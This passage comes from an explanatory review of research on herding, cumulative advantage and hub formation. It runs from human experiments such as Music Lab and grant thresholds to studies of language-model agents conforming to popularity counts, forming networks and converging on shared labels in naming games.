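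*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) analysed the European grant competition mentioned earlier, where the stakes were higher. The main Dutch research funder ranks young scientists by their review scores and gives those above a threshold an early-career grant of €250,000. Among scientists who scored just above the threshold, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those just below it. Over eight years, those just above it also received about €180,000 more in funding, not counting the first grant. Publications and citations did not jump at the threshold, so better research is unlikely to explain the difference.

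Part of the gap arose because only 40% of the narrow losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the narrow winners. Dividing the success rates by these figures shows that, among those who applied, about 25% of the losers and 44% of the winners were successful. This comparison is less clean than the one between all narrow losers and winners, because losers who try again may differ from those who give up. AI agents don't get discouraged, but a developer may well withdraw an agent that nobody hires, which would also keep early losers from competing again.

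### When a false lead corrects itself

The winners and losers in these studies were about equally good. A lasting gap between them was therefore unfair, but it was not entrenchment, which would hold back a better candidate.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) ran another music market, with 12,207 participants. They inverted the songs' popularity, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the songs with the greatest appeal eventually recovered their popularity.

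Van de Rijt (2019) argues in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* that such recoveries are the usual outcome. Suppose people choose one at a time between A and B, and most would choose B without knowing earlier choices. Let *s* be the share of earlier choices that went to A, and *f*(*s*) the chance that the next person picks A. A can keep its lead only if *f*(*s*) is at least *s* for some *s* above one half. Otherwise, each new group of choosers favours A less than the previous choosers did, and the lead disappears.

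In van de Rijt's example, 15% of people would choose A on their own, but by chance 95% of the first choosers picked it. If later choosers weigh their own taste and the crowd's choices equally, 55% of them choose A. Once they match the first choosers in number, A's overall share has fallen to 75%. The next people then choose A 45% of the time, and A's share eventually returns to 15%.

The same arithmetic shows how slow the correction can be. Suppose each person gives weight *w* to the current share and 1 − *w* to their own taste. In this example, *f*(*s*) is then 0.15 × (1 − *w*) + *ws*, which is below *s* whenever *s* exceeds 0.15 and *w* is less than 1, so A's lead always fades eventually. But the gap remaining after *n* choices is proportional to *n* to the power −(1 − *w*). Halving the gap takes four times as many choices at *w* = 0.5 and about a thousand times as many at *w* = 0.9. In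 an experiment that stops after a few hundred choices, this slow correction could easily look like lock-in.

Van de Rijt re-examined six experiments in which researchers had made an inferior option look popular, and found that the better option was gaining in all of them. The oldest are Solomon Asch's, from the 1950s, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing several others give an obviously wrong answer. People repeated the wrong answer 37% of the time when the others were unanimous, but only 9% of the time when just one of the others gave the right answer. In Music Lab, the popularity of songs was still moving towards their quality when the trials ended. Van de Rijt then ran a new experiment with longer sequences of choices, and the better option ended up dominant in every trial.

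This argument applies only where popularity affects what people believe or feel pressured to do. It also applies only if everyone can still find the unpopular options and those options are worth as much as before. Van de Rijt explicitly excludes limited shelf space, unequal media attention and products that improve as more people use them. Systems of AI agents will often fall under these exceptions. For example, a search tool may return only the ten most popular agents, and an agent that learns from its jobs improves by being hired.

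### Music Lab with language models

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Music Lab experiment for language models. The researchers generated 48 new songs, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data, and used only the titles and lyrics. Each agent saw all 48 titles and picked four. It then read the lyrics of those four and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent's turn. Agents acted only once and exchanged no messages. To give the agents different tastes, the researchers assigned each one an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres.

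The experiment covered 13 models, and each population used only one of them. Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents, who saw the titles in random order without any counts, and 16 other worlds of 720 agents each. In the eight weak-influence worlds, agents saw the counts, but the titles were still in random order. In the eight strong-influence worlds, the songs were listed from most to least recommended, and agents were told this in the instructions. The experiment used 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total.

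Hashemi and colleagues used two main measures. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. If *p*(*i*) is song *i*'s share of recommendations in an influence world and *q*(*i*) is its share in the independent world, then

*D* = Σ *p*(*i*) × log(*p*(*i*) / *q*(*i*)),

where the sum runs over all 48 songs. It is zero if the shares are identical. (The researchers added half a recommendation to every count to avoid dividing by zero.)

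High divergence does not by itself show that early accidents decided the outcome. If seeing the counts pushed every world towards the same three songs, *D* would be high but the result would be perfectly predictable. The second measure, unpredictability, therefore compares the influence worlds with each other. With *p*ⱼ(*i*) for song *i*'s share in world *j*, it is

*U* = average of |*p*ⱼ(*i*) − *p*ₖ(*i*)| over all 28 pairs of worlds *j* and *k* and all 48 songs.

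Visible counts changed the recommendations of all 13 models. Average divergence under weak influence was about nine times that in the original Music Lab data, and under strong influence it was about four times as high. These multiples overstate how much further the models' shares moved, because *D* grows faster than the shift in shares. With two songs and an independent split of 50–50, a shift to 60–40 gives *D* = 0.020 and a shift to 80–20 gives 0.193. The second shift is three times as large, but *D* is nearly ten times as high. A ninefold divergence might therefore mean that the models' shares moved around three times as far as the human ones.

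Multiplying unpredictability (*U*) by 24, half the number of songs, gives the fraction of recommendations in one world that would have to go to different songs to match another world. Under strong influence, *U* averaged 0.0239 across the models, so this fraction was 57%. Between two random halves of an independent world, it was only about 7%. The same model reading the same lyrics thus produced mostly different hits from one run to the next. All 13 models were more unpredictable than people under weak influence, but under strong influence Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less so.

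The counts also made success more unequal. The average Gini coefficient was 0.446 in the independent worlds, 0.706 under weak influence and 0.794 under strong influence. People choosing independently had a coefficient of only 0.187, so the models concentrated on fewer songs even without feedback. This may be because all agents in a population were copies of one model with different personas.

To see how much early choices mattered, Hashemi and colleagues tested whether a song's share among the first 30 agents in a world or its independent appeal was more closely correlated with its share among all later agents. The early share was the better predictor for every model under strong influence, and for every model except GPT-5 under weak influence. The table gives some of the correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

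| Population | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.741 | 0.947 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |
| Average of 5 reasoning models | 0.738 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.882 |
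| Average of 8 other models | 0.487 | 0.866 | 0.336 | 0.932 |

A high correlation with the first 30 agents can arise without herding, since early and late agents may like the same songs. Shared taste probably explains much of the correlation for GPT-5, where appeal also predicts popularity well. It can't explain the correlation for Gemma 3 4B, a small model, because under strong influence its later agents reproduced the early ranking almost perfectly, even though that ranking had little to do with what the model recommended on its own.

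Hashemi and colleagues also tested for self-correction, using van de Rijt's method. They split the recommendations in each influence world into earlier and later halves, and computed the rank correlation between popularity and appeal in each half. If the correlation rises, the later choices are closer to independent judgement. In Music Lab the correlation rose in 15 of 16 worlds, from 0.633 to 0.773 on average under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. Among the language models it rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the models might still correct themselves over longer sequences.

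### Which models follow less

Susceptibility varied widely between models. Five of the 13 were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The other eight diverged 2.4 times as far from their independent choices as the reasoning models did under weak influence, and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far.

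More capable models also followed the crowd less. Hashemi and colleagues compared divergence with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, scientific reasoning and other skills. The rank correlation was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weak-influence result narrowly missed statistical significance. The correlations for unpredictability, measured relative to each model's own independent baseline, were −0.73 and −0.72.

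With only 13 models, one can't tell whether capability or reasoning is responsible, because the reasoning models also scored higher, averaging 32 against 11 for the others. A few cases hint that reasoning matters separately. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with a score of 19, diverged less under strong influence than Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 24 without reasoning. But GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model with the same score as DeepSeek-R1, did not show this resistance. Reasoning models can also take the crowd into account, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it mentioned the songs' popularity in every log of its written reasoning. The models that followed the crowd less did not reliably correct themselves.

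The researchers also lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 under strong influence, using the eight models that don't reason. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Average divergence rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75, and unpredictability barely changed. The rise makes sense because a lower temperature makes a model more likely to pick whatever it already favours, which under strong influence is the popular song. In the simplest case, where a model picks an option with a single word, a temperature of 0.7 raises every probability to the power 1/0.7 before rescaling. This would turn a reinforcement exponent of 0.8 into 1.14, enough to make an urn model end in a monopoly instead of shares that even out.

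The other change was to let agents read 12 songs instead of four. Average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, with a drop in all 13 models. Unpredictability fell much less, from 0.0239 to 0.0201, and 48% of recommendations still went to different songs in different worlds. Reading more songs brought agents closer to their independent choices overall, but early accidents still decided many of the hits.

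### From songs to agents

Songs are an imperfect stand-in for AI agents. At the first stage, an agent in the experiment knew only a song's title and count. It could learn little about the lyrics from the title, so relying on the count was reasonable. An agent that could see test results for each candidate might rely on the count less. The experiment also had no right answer. A song's appeal was measured by what the same model recommended without seeing counts, and an agent that recommended a dull song suffered no consequences. An agent that hires a bad programmer gets broken code, which would give it a reason to choose differently next time if it remembers.

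The experiment left out some things that could make herding worse. The agents could not argue with each other, and nobody rewarded them for agreeing. The songs did not get better as they became more popular, whereas an agent might improve as it is hired more often. Hashemi and colleagues expect susceptibility on simple tasks like this one to decline as models improve, but warn that it may grow if tasks become harder and social pressure increases.

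The comparison with people is only a rough guide. People heard the music, chose how many songs to sample and downloaded the ones they wanted to keep, while the agents read lyrics, had to pick exactly four and recommended songs to others. Any of these differences might explain part of the gap. People also strongly preferred songs near the top of the list even when the order was random, whereas most of the models showed no such preference. Some of the human herding on the ranked list therefore came from a habit of starting at the top, which suggests that the gap under strong influence is even larger than reported. To separate the effects of position and popularity in models, Hashemi and colleagues suggest listing the least popular songs first, so that a preference for early positions and a preference for popular songs would favor different songs.

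Using a single model per population probably matters too. If one copy overreacts to a count of 12, the others will too, and no agent that responds differently is there to interrupt them, as the lone dissenter did in Asch's experiments. Mixed groups might correct themselves better, but this experiment did not test them. It also did not include the strongest models of late 2026. The highest scorer among the 13 models was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so extending the trend to much stronger models is plausible but untested.

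Other recent experiments, several of which Hashemi and colleagues summarise, suggest that models also respond to popularity when the choice isn't about songs. Wu and colleagues (2025) had models choose between options on a question-and-answer platform, sometimes showing them made-up popularity counts. The counts reinforced the models' existing preferences and also drew them towards options that others favoured. Zhong and colleagues (2025) had 100 agents rate a film one after another while seeing the average rating so far, and later ratings stayed close to it. Peng and colleagues (2026) found that agents' responses to popularity counts on a simulated microblogging site depended on how much information the agents had to handle and on what the prompt presented as normal behaviour.

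Training agents to ignore others would not be enough, because the crowd is sometimes right. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested ways of reducing conformity in 23 models. Methods that made a model better at resisting wrong answers from its peers generally made it worse at accepting right ones. Reasoning improved both abilities on questions that a model could work out for itself, but the trade-off remained on harder science questions and questions of fact. Choosing another agent often resembles answering a question of fact, since a model can't work out a stranger's track record by reasoning.

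## How agents choose partners and form hubs

The growing-network models predict that hubs form when newcomers prefer well-connected members. To test whether language models have this preference, researchers let agents join a network one at a time. Each newcomer receives a list of the existing members, usually with the number of links each one has, and picks a fixed number of them to link to. The experimenter then adds the links and updates the counts before the next agent joins.

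### Popular agents and popular names

*Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models* (De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia, 2023) reported the first such experiment, which used GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers told each agent that it had entered a virtual social network and had to connect to a certain number of people. Every member had a random three-character name, and the order of the member list changed at each step.

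In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5 agents, a handful of agents received nearly all the links. In theory, this happens when the reinforcement exponent is above 1. But the network was still very unequal when the researchers hid the link counts from newcomers. Older agents also had no advantage over younger ones. The researchers traced the inequality to the agents' names. GPT-3.5 picks some strings of letters more often than others, perhaps because they are more common in its training text.

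To remove this effect, they shuffled the names among the agents before every choice, while keeping track of each agent's links. The table shows the results of the four versions of the experiment.

| | Link counts visible | Link counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Names fixed** | A few hubs with nearly all the links | Large inequality, unrelated to age |
| **Names shuffled** | Large inequality, with older agents ahead | Random network with little inequality |

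GPT-3.5 tends to choose agents with certain names, even though the names don't make them more capable. When names were fixed and counts were hidden, this bias was enough to concentrate links without feedback. When counts were visible, agents with favored names also benefited from their early popularity, so anyone who saw only this version would have overestimated the effect of feedback.

De Marzo and colleagues then measured the feedback with shuffled names by estimating how likely a newcomer was to choose an agent with *k* links. They added up these probabilities for all link counts up to *k*. If the probability is proportional to *k*, this total grows with the square of *k*. The total came closer to this pattern as the network grew from 300 to 2,500 agents, which suggests a reinforcement exponent near 1.

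But the hubs were larger than strictly proportional attachment would produce. The number of agents with *k* links fell in proportion to *k* to the power −1.93, so agents with ten times as many links were about 85 times as rare. In Barabási and Albert's model the power is −3, and they would be 1,000 times as rare. Perhaps newcomers chose proportionally among the well-connected agents but mostly ignored those with only a link or two. In the growing-network models, that small change makes a network much more unequal.

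### Newer models attach more strongly

Papachristou and Yuan (2025), in *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs*, grew networks of 200 agents with several models. Agents joining a network saw who was linked to whom and had to work out from this who was popular. All the models chose well-connected agents more often than chance would predict, though GPT-3.5 had the weakest preference. Lowering the temperature made GPT-3.5 favour hubs more.

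In an earlier version of the study, *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (2024), Papachristou and Yuan report that GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 tended to pick agents with many links. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 instead tended to pick the agent with the most links, which produced star-shaped networks.

The power-law exponents in this study are harder to interpret. Papachristou and Yuan treat a larger exponent as a sign of stronger hubs when they compare models, but of weaker hubs when they compare settings such as school and work. A larger exponent can accompany either. In a star network, nearly every agent has only one link, so the fitted curve can be very steep even though the hub is enormous. The newcomers' actual choices are therefore better evidence.

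Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, collected more than a million decisions from Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout. Each agent joining the network saw only a random sample of 10 or 50 members with their link counts, and the network grew to 1,500 agents. For comparison, the researchers simulated newcomers that chose in proportion to link counts and others that always chose the best-connected members of their sample.

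All four models behaved much more like the second rule, so their attachment was steeper than proportional. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert suggest that the models may prefer to connect to the most popular members, or may simply be using the only information they have. The researchers did not shuffle the names, so some of the inequality may come from the kind of name preference that De Marzo and colleagues found.

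Showing newcomers only a sample of existing agents limits how large a hub can grow, even if everyone who sees the hub picks it. Suppose newcomers always choose the best-connected agents in a sample of 50. As the network grows, the leading hub appears in a shrinking fraction of samples and ends up with about 220 links in a network of 1,500. With samples of 10, the hub would have about 60 links. If every newcomer saw the full list, it would have nearly 1,500.

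In the Music Lab experiment on language models, Hashemi and colleagues found instead that more capable models followed the crowd less. But those models could read the lyrics before recommending a song, whereas the newcomers here had only connections to judge by. A well-connected contact may also be more useful in a social network, so a capable model has some reason to pick the hub.

### When newcomers know more than a number

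Popularity matters less when agents have other information. Papachristou and Yuan also gave models profiles from real networks and asked them to choose among 5 or 15 candidates. They estimated how much each choice depended on a candidate's number of links, its similarity to the chooser and the number of contacts the two shared. The table gives the coefficients for number of links and similarity, for friendships at one American college and for contacts within a company.

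| Model | College: links | College: similarity | Company: links | Company: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 1.06 | −0.94 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.34 | 2.13 | 1.38 | −0.85 |
| GPT-4 | 0.41 | 1.95 | 0.42 | −1.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.71 | −2.44 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.28 | 2.43 | 1.04 | −0.36 |

A coefficient of zero means no effect. For GPT-4o mini in the college network, a candidate one standard deviation higher on the score for links had 1.4 times the odds of being chosen, while the same difference in similarity multiplied the odds by 8.4. In the company, similarity counted against a candidate because agents playing ordinary employees wanted to link to managers. Being well connected mattered more there, multiplying the odds by 4. (These coefficients are not reinforcement exponents, since they are scaled to how much the candidates in each network differ.)

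Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found a similar shift when they gave each agent one social attribute, such as political orientation or gender. Each network had 350 agents, and each newcomer linked to three agents from a sample of 50. The researchers measured segregation with a coefficient that is 0 if agents mix at random and 1 if they link only to agents who share their attribute. The coefficient was between 0.94 and 0.98 for political orientation in all four models, but for gender it was 0.24 with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 0.85 with GPT-4o mini.

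Hubs also attracted fewer of the other agents when GPT-4o mini agents could see each other's politics. A second coefficient, which is strongly negative when poorly connected agents link to well-connected ones, weakened from −0.50 to −0.24. A network split into two camps can still have hubs, but each hub attracts few newcomers from the other camp.

Attributes can also give one group an advantage. Agents labelled male linked to agents labelled female more often than the reverse, and the female agents averaged 7.37 links, compared with 4.51 for the male agents. Agents without a college degree likewise sought out those with one, although none of these labels made an agent better at anything. In *Multi-AI-Agent Social Networks*, a short summary of the research, Hilbert calls such groups "attractors" and adds that the models differ too much for there to be a universal AI behaviour.

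In all these experiments, agents choose from a list. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) criticises this approach because it does not let ties emerge from repeated communication. The paper also warns that a single run cannot show whether a pattern is reproducible, though Mehdizadeh and Hilbert repeated each of their experiments 30 times. In the paper's own experiment, 50 agents with memories talk freely on three social platforms.

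The newcomers also had no task, and the candidates were all equally capable. The experiments therefore show that language models favour popular agents, but not whether this preference puts more capable agents at a disadvantage.

### A network with a task

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) gave the agents tasks and made some of them more capable than others. In one task, agents answer a question about a book passage that is cut into five snippets. Each agent has only one snippet, so it may need information from others. In the other, agents debate a question and revise their answers.

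Each network contains two types of agent, which differ in their underlying model, their assigned role, or both. It starts with two agents of each type and no links, then develops for 100 steps. At each step, an administrator program randomly selects one of three events: a new agent joins and approaches existing ones (25% chance), a new agent joins and existing ones approach it (25%), or existing agents approach each other (50%). A run therefore ends with about 54 agents.

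Three times in each step, one agent approaches another with a paragraph meant to persuade it to work together. The recipient sees this pitch and the sender's snippet, then accepts or refuses. If it accepts, it decides how many tokens (the small chunks of text that language models process), how many extra rounds of conversation, and how much reasoning effort to allow. These three numbers form the weight of the link from sender to recipient. The administrator rescales the weights so that every step adds the same total weight.

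The researchers measure a type's influence by dividing the weight of its outgoing links by the weight of its incoming links. A type with a ratio above 1 informs others more than they inform it. Since every outgoing link is also another agent's incoming link, one type can have a ratio above 1 only if the other type's ratio is below 1.

### The prominence equation

To predict which type becomes prominent, Zhang and Krishnamurthy track each type's share of all the weight so far. Let *θ* be type R's share after *t* steps, and let *Δ* be its share of the weight added in the next step. Its new share is then

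*θ* + (*Δ* − *θ*)/(*t* + 1).

This is a running average. The full version keeps six such shares, one for incoming links and one for outgoing links in each of the three kinds of communication.

*Δ* depends on chance, but also on *θ*, because the administrator is more likely to select agents of a prominent type. Let *F*(*θ*) be the average value of *Δ* when R's current share is *θ*. As in van de Rijt's argument about self-correction, R's share tends to rise where *F*(*θ*) is above *θ* and to fall where *F*(*θ*) is below *θ*, so it can settle only at a fixed point, where *F*(*θ*) = *θ*.

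For example, if recipients treat both types equally, *F*(*θ*) is 0.2 + 0.6*θ* with the settings in the experiments. If R has 90% of the weight, it receives on average only 74% of the next step's weight, so its share falls, and if it has 10%, it receives 26%, so its share rises. In both cases R's share approaches 50%, the only fixed point. If recipients grant R more weight than the other type, the fixed point moves in R's favour.

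Zhang and Krishnamurthy estimated *F* for real agents by fitting a model of how much weight each type of agent gives to its own members and to the other type. On the question-answering task, the equation's predictions of the shares over 100 steps were off by an average of about 10% for a network of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini agents, and 11% for one of Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents.

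### Stronger models and louder roles

When agents differed only in their model, those with the stronger model generally became more central. This was true of both pairs above and of Llama 3.3 70B against Llama 3.1 8B. In comparisons between companies, GPT was more central than Llama, Gemini more than Qwen, and Grok more than Mistral. The gap varied between tasks and pairs.

These results do not prove that the agents recognised better work. Each recipient saw which model the sender was running on and had to decide based on which agent it judged more reliable. An agent could prefer GPT-4.1 to GPT-4.1 mini because of the name. A stronger model may also write a more persuasive pitch. In the only question-answering example that Zhang and Krishnamurthy print, one snippet contains the whole answer, so an agent's usefulness there depends more on its snippet than on its model.

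Next, the researchers gave every agent the same model but different roles. Explainers became more central than Verifiers, Proponents more central than Opponents, and Comprehensive Analysts more central than Selective Analysts. These differences appeared with both Gemini and GPT. They generally persisted even when the researchers ran the more central roles on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the others on the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a few words in the instructions could matter more than a large difference in capability.

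Zhang and Krishnamurthy call this a glass-ceiling effect, after the barriers that keep some groups of people out of top positions despite equal qualifications. The comparison fits best where the disadvantaged agents had information that others needed and ignored. But a Verifier checks what others produce, so it should receive more than it sends, and its low ratio of outgoing to incoming weight may partly reflect a sensible division of labour. An Opponent whose objections no other agent reads is a clearer case of lost influence.

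### What hubs do to true and false claims

Whether central agents help the group depends on what they pass on. To study this, the researchers let a network form, froze its links and ran five rounds of communication. In each round, they measured the fractions of agents that gave correct and made-up answers, averaged over 50 questions.

When the more reliable agents were central, correct answers spread and made-up ones became rarer. When the less reliable agents were central, the opposite happened. False claims that started with peripheral agents often spread only to a few neighbours. All the agents in this test used Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the test shows the effect of putting reliable or unreliable agents at the centre, not strong or weak models.

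Zhang and Krishnamurthy also tested a damper. Whenever an agent of the favoured type sends information to one of the other type, the damper subtracts a fixed amount, the attenuation coefficient, from each component of the link's weight, but never takes it below zero. At a coefficient of 0.2, a weight of 0.5 drops to 0.3 and a weight of 0.1 disappears. (The paper calls this number a preferential-attachment bias coefficient, although raising it weakens the bias.)

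Raising the coefficient led to a modest increase in the share of truthful answers when the prominent agents were less reliable, but gradually reduced that share when they were more reliable. Answer quality in the debate task changed in the same way. The damper therefore helps only if the designer knows that the prominent agents are the less reliable ones, and using it without knowing this may do harm.

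It also differs from a rule that discards old successes or makes some choices at random, because it does not depend on an agent's record and cuts a favoured newcomer's links by as much as a long-standing hub's. In terms of the urn models, it lowers the attractiveness of one type without changing the reinforcement exponent. It would not stop an early agent from getting ahead of equally good agents of its own type.

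### How much of the feedback is built in

Zhang and Krishnamurthy say that their protocol leaves agents free to evaluate collaborators, but an administrator decides which agents meet. It selects types largely in proportion to the weight they have already accumulated. With the settings used in the experiments, that weight accounts for about 80% of a type's chance of selection, and the number of agents of that type accounts for the rest. The researchers justify this by saying that agents with limited computing power can't inspect everyone. That is reasonable for a large platform, but it means the experiment assumes some of the feedback it is supposed to reveal.

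Most of the result may be assumed. The instructions printed in the paper do not include a sender's number of links, so an agent can reject a weak pitch or favour a famous model, but it can't favour a sender for having many links. The recipients decide which type is more attractive, but the administrator reinforces that advantage.

The formula *F*(*θ*) = 0.2 + 0.6*θ* gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose the recipients' preferences add 5 percentage points to R's share of the weight in each step. Without feedback, R would settle 5 points above an equal share. With this rule, it settles 12.5 points above, because 5/(1 − 0.6) = 12.5. Zhang and Krishnamurthy report no runs in which the administrator offered candidates at random, which would show how large the gap is without this boost.

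The feedback also works between types, not between individual agents. After selecting a type, the administrator picks one of its members at random, so an Explainer with many links is no more likely to be selected than one with none. The experiment can therefore show Explainers as a group becoming more prominent because they already are, but not one Explainer pulling ahead of the rest because of its own early success.

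Another limit is that the theorem, which proves that the shares converge to a fixed point, assumes that there is only one stable fixed point and that the network reaches it from any start. This assumption rules out early leads locking in. It excludes the Pólya urn, where *F*(*θ*) equals *θ* and so every share is a fixed point, and it excludes reinforcement with an exponent above 1, which has stable fixed points at both ends.

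In this theory, the glass-ceiling effect can still entrench weaker agents, which may keep their position while better ones are available. They keep it because recipients continue to give their role more weight, not because they started ahead. If the designer swapped the roles, the advantage should eventually pass to the agents newly assigned the favored role.

Even so, a temporary lead could outlast an experiment this short. Under the same formula, a type that was ahead by luck at step 20 would on average still have a little over half of that lead when the run ends at step 100.

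### Links as a reward for good answers

If central agents can spread the truth, a designer might want to choose which agents become central. In *Information Diffusion and Preferential Attachment in a Network of Large Language Models*, Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025) use a central controller that gives more links to agents with a good reputation. An agent's reputation depends on how its neighbours grade its answers, not on how many links it has.

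The experiment used 100 agents running Llama 3.1 8B. Each received one paragraph of a document, and 30% received one containing the answer to a question. The agents repeatedly reconsidered their answers after seeing their neighbours' answers. Every 200 iterations they also graded their neighbours, without access to their own paragraphs, so that what they had read would not affect the grades.

The controller then made a few changes to the network, adding links so that more agents could hear from highly graded ones and removing links to badly graded ones. Average grades differed only slightly, but in the right direction, with truthful agents at 6.65, agents that said they didn't know at 5.50, and agents that made up an answer at 4.98.

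Across 20 questions with five runs each, the network settled at about 90% truthful agents and 10% with made-up answers. It reached truthful answers more consistently than networks that were built around central agents and didn't use the grades. But those networks stayed fixed while the controller kept revising its own, so part of the improvement may come from rewiring, whether or not it is based on grades. A fairer comparison would also rewire the other networks, using popularity in place of grades.

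A popular agent that starts making things up can lose links under this rule, but not under one based on link counts alone. However, the rule favours established agents, because the controller acts only on agents with enough neighbours for their average grade to be trustworthy. A truthful newcomer with two neighbours can't gain links this way until it has acquired more neighbours some other way.

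## Whether stronger models steer what a group agrees on

Some agents may have more influence than others even if they all have the same contacts and the same chance to speak. Researchers test this with the naming game, in which a group of agents repeatedly names the same object. A program picks two agents at random, a speaker and a listener. The speaker sends one label, usually a meaningless string such as "fmhja", and the listener adds it to its memory, which holds only the last few labels it has heard. An agent sees the labels in its memory in its prompt whenever it speaks. In the basic game, no label is correct and agents get no reward for agreeing, but the group still tends to settle on a single label.

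### When chance picks the winner

In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) played the game with groups whose agents all used the same model. When 24 GPT-4o agents chose among three labels, each label won some trials. An agent's first choice is arbitrary, but the listener stores that label in its memory and becomes more likely to repeat it. A few early arbitrary choices can therefore spread to the whole group. Tanaka calls this memetic drift, after the genetic drift that makes some gene variants common by chance.

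In the simplest version of Tanaka's model, listeners always adopt the label they have just heard. A label's chance of winning then equals its starting share, so a label that 18 of 24 agents hold takes over the group 75% of the time. A Pólya urn with the same start also has an expected final share of 75%, but it settles on a mixture of colours. The naming game ends with one winner because agents forget old labels.

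Chance matters less in large groups. Tanaka had GPT-4o agents choose between "Dog" and "Cat", with a slight bias towards "Cat". In groups of 8 either label could win, but in groups of 800 "Cat" won consistently. In Tanaka's formula, the logarithm of the favoured label's odds of winning is proportional to the number of agents. A favoured label that wins 60% of the time in groups of 8 would therefore win about 98% of the time in groups of 80.

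*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in another version of the game. Both agents in a pair choose a word at the same time and earn points if the words match. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and practically all runs with 1,000. The group size at which one word became certain to win ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

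Testing a single agent doesn't always predict which word a group will agree on. A Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay". Flint and colleagues used the same model for every agent in a group, so no agent could have an advantage over the others, although a word could still be favored.

### When a group mixes models

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, put three models from the same family into one group, for example Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each group had 24 agents, 8 per model, each with a memory that held up to 20 labels. The researchers first filled every agent's memory with its model's label, so the group began in complete disagreement and the label it ended up with showed which model had prevailed. They also rotated the labels among the models so that an appealing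 label would not favour one of them.

The experiment included 108 trials for each of seven model families: Claude 5, Gemini, Gemma 4, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.5. In all seven, the strongest model's label won most often and the weakest model's won least often. Chance alone would give each model a third of the wins. The largest Gemma 4 model won 78% of its trials, while the smallest models in the Gemma and Qwen families won only 7% to 9%.

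All the agents, including the winning model's, first moved away from their own labels towards a mixture of the three, and then the whole group moved to one label.

Minegishi and colleagues also ran groups with two models, 12 agents each and a memory of six labels. The table shows how often the larger model's label won in 48 trials. (The numbers in some model names give their size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.)

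| Larger model | Smaller model | Wins for the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 E4B | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | Qwen 3.5 35B | 83% |

In the Gemma and Qwen families, a longer memory helped the larger model, which won 88% to 92% of trials with a memory of 40. GPT-5 did not benefit from a longer memory and won 62% of trials with a memory of 20.

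When the researchers mixed three models of similar size from different families, none clearly dominated. Gemma 4 31B won 39% of the trials, Qwen 2.5 32B won 36% and Qwen 3.5 27B won 25%.

### Why the larger model's label spreads

Minegishi and colleagues attribute these results to each model's assertion strength, *w*, which is how strongly it follows the majority label in its own memory. At *w* = 0, an agent whose memory is 60% one label sends that label 60% of the time. At *w* = 2.52, the value for the smallest Gemma 4 model, it sends that label 72% of the time, and at *w* = 3.44, the value for the largest, 77%. As other labels enter its memory, an agent with a high *w* keeps sending its original label for longer than one with a low *w*, which soon starts passing on what it hears.

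Their equation for the whole group gives each label the assertion strength of the model that started with it. If *x* is a label's share of the agents' answers, the share changes at a rate of

*x* × (*wx* − *A*),

where *A* is the average of *wx* over all labels, weighted by their shares. One unit of time is how long it takes to replace an agent's whole memory, which is about 20 rounds here. In a round, each agent listens once on average.

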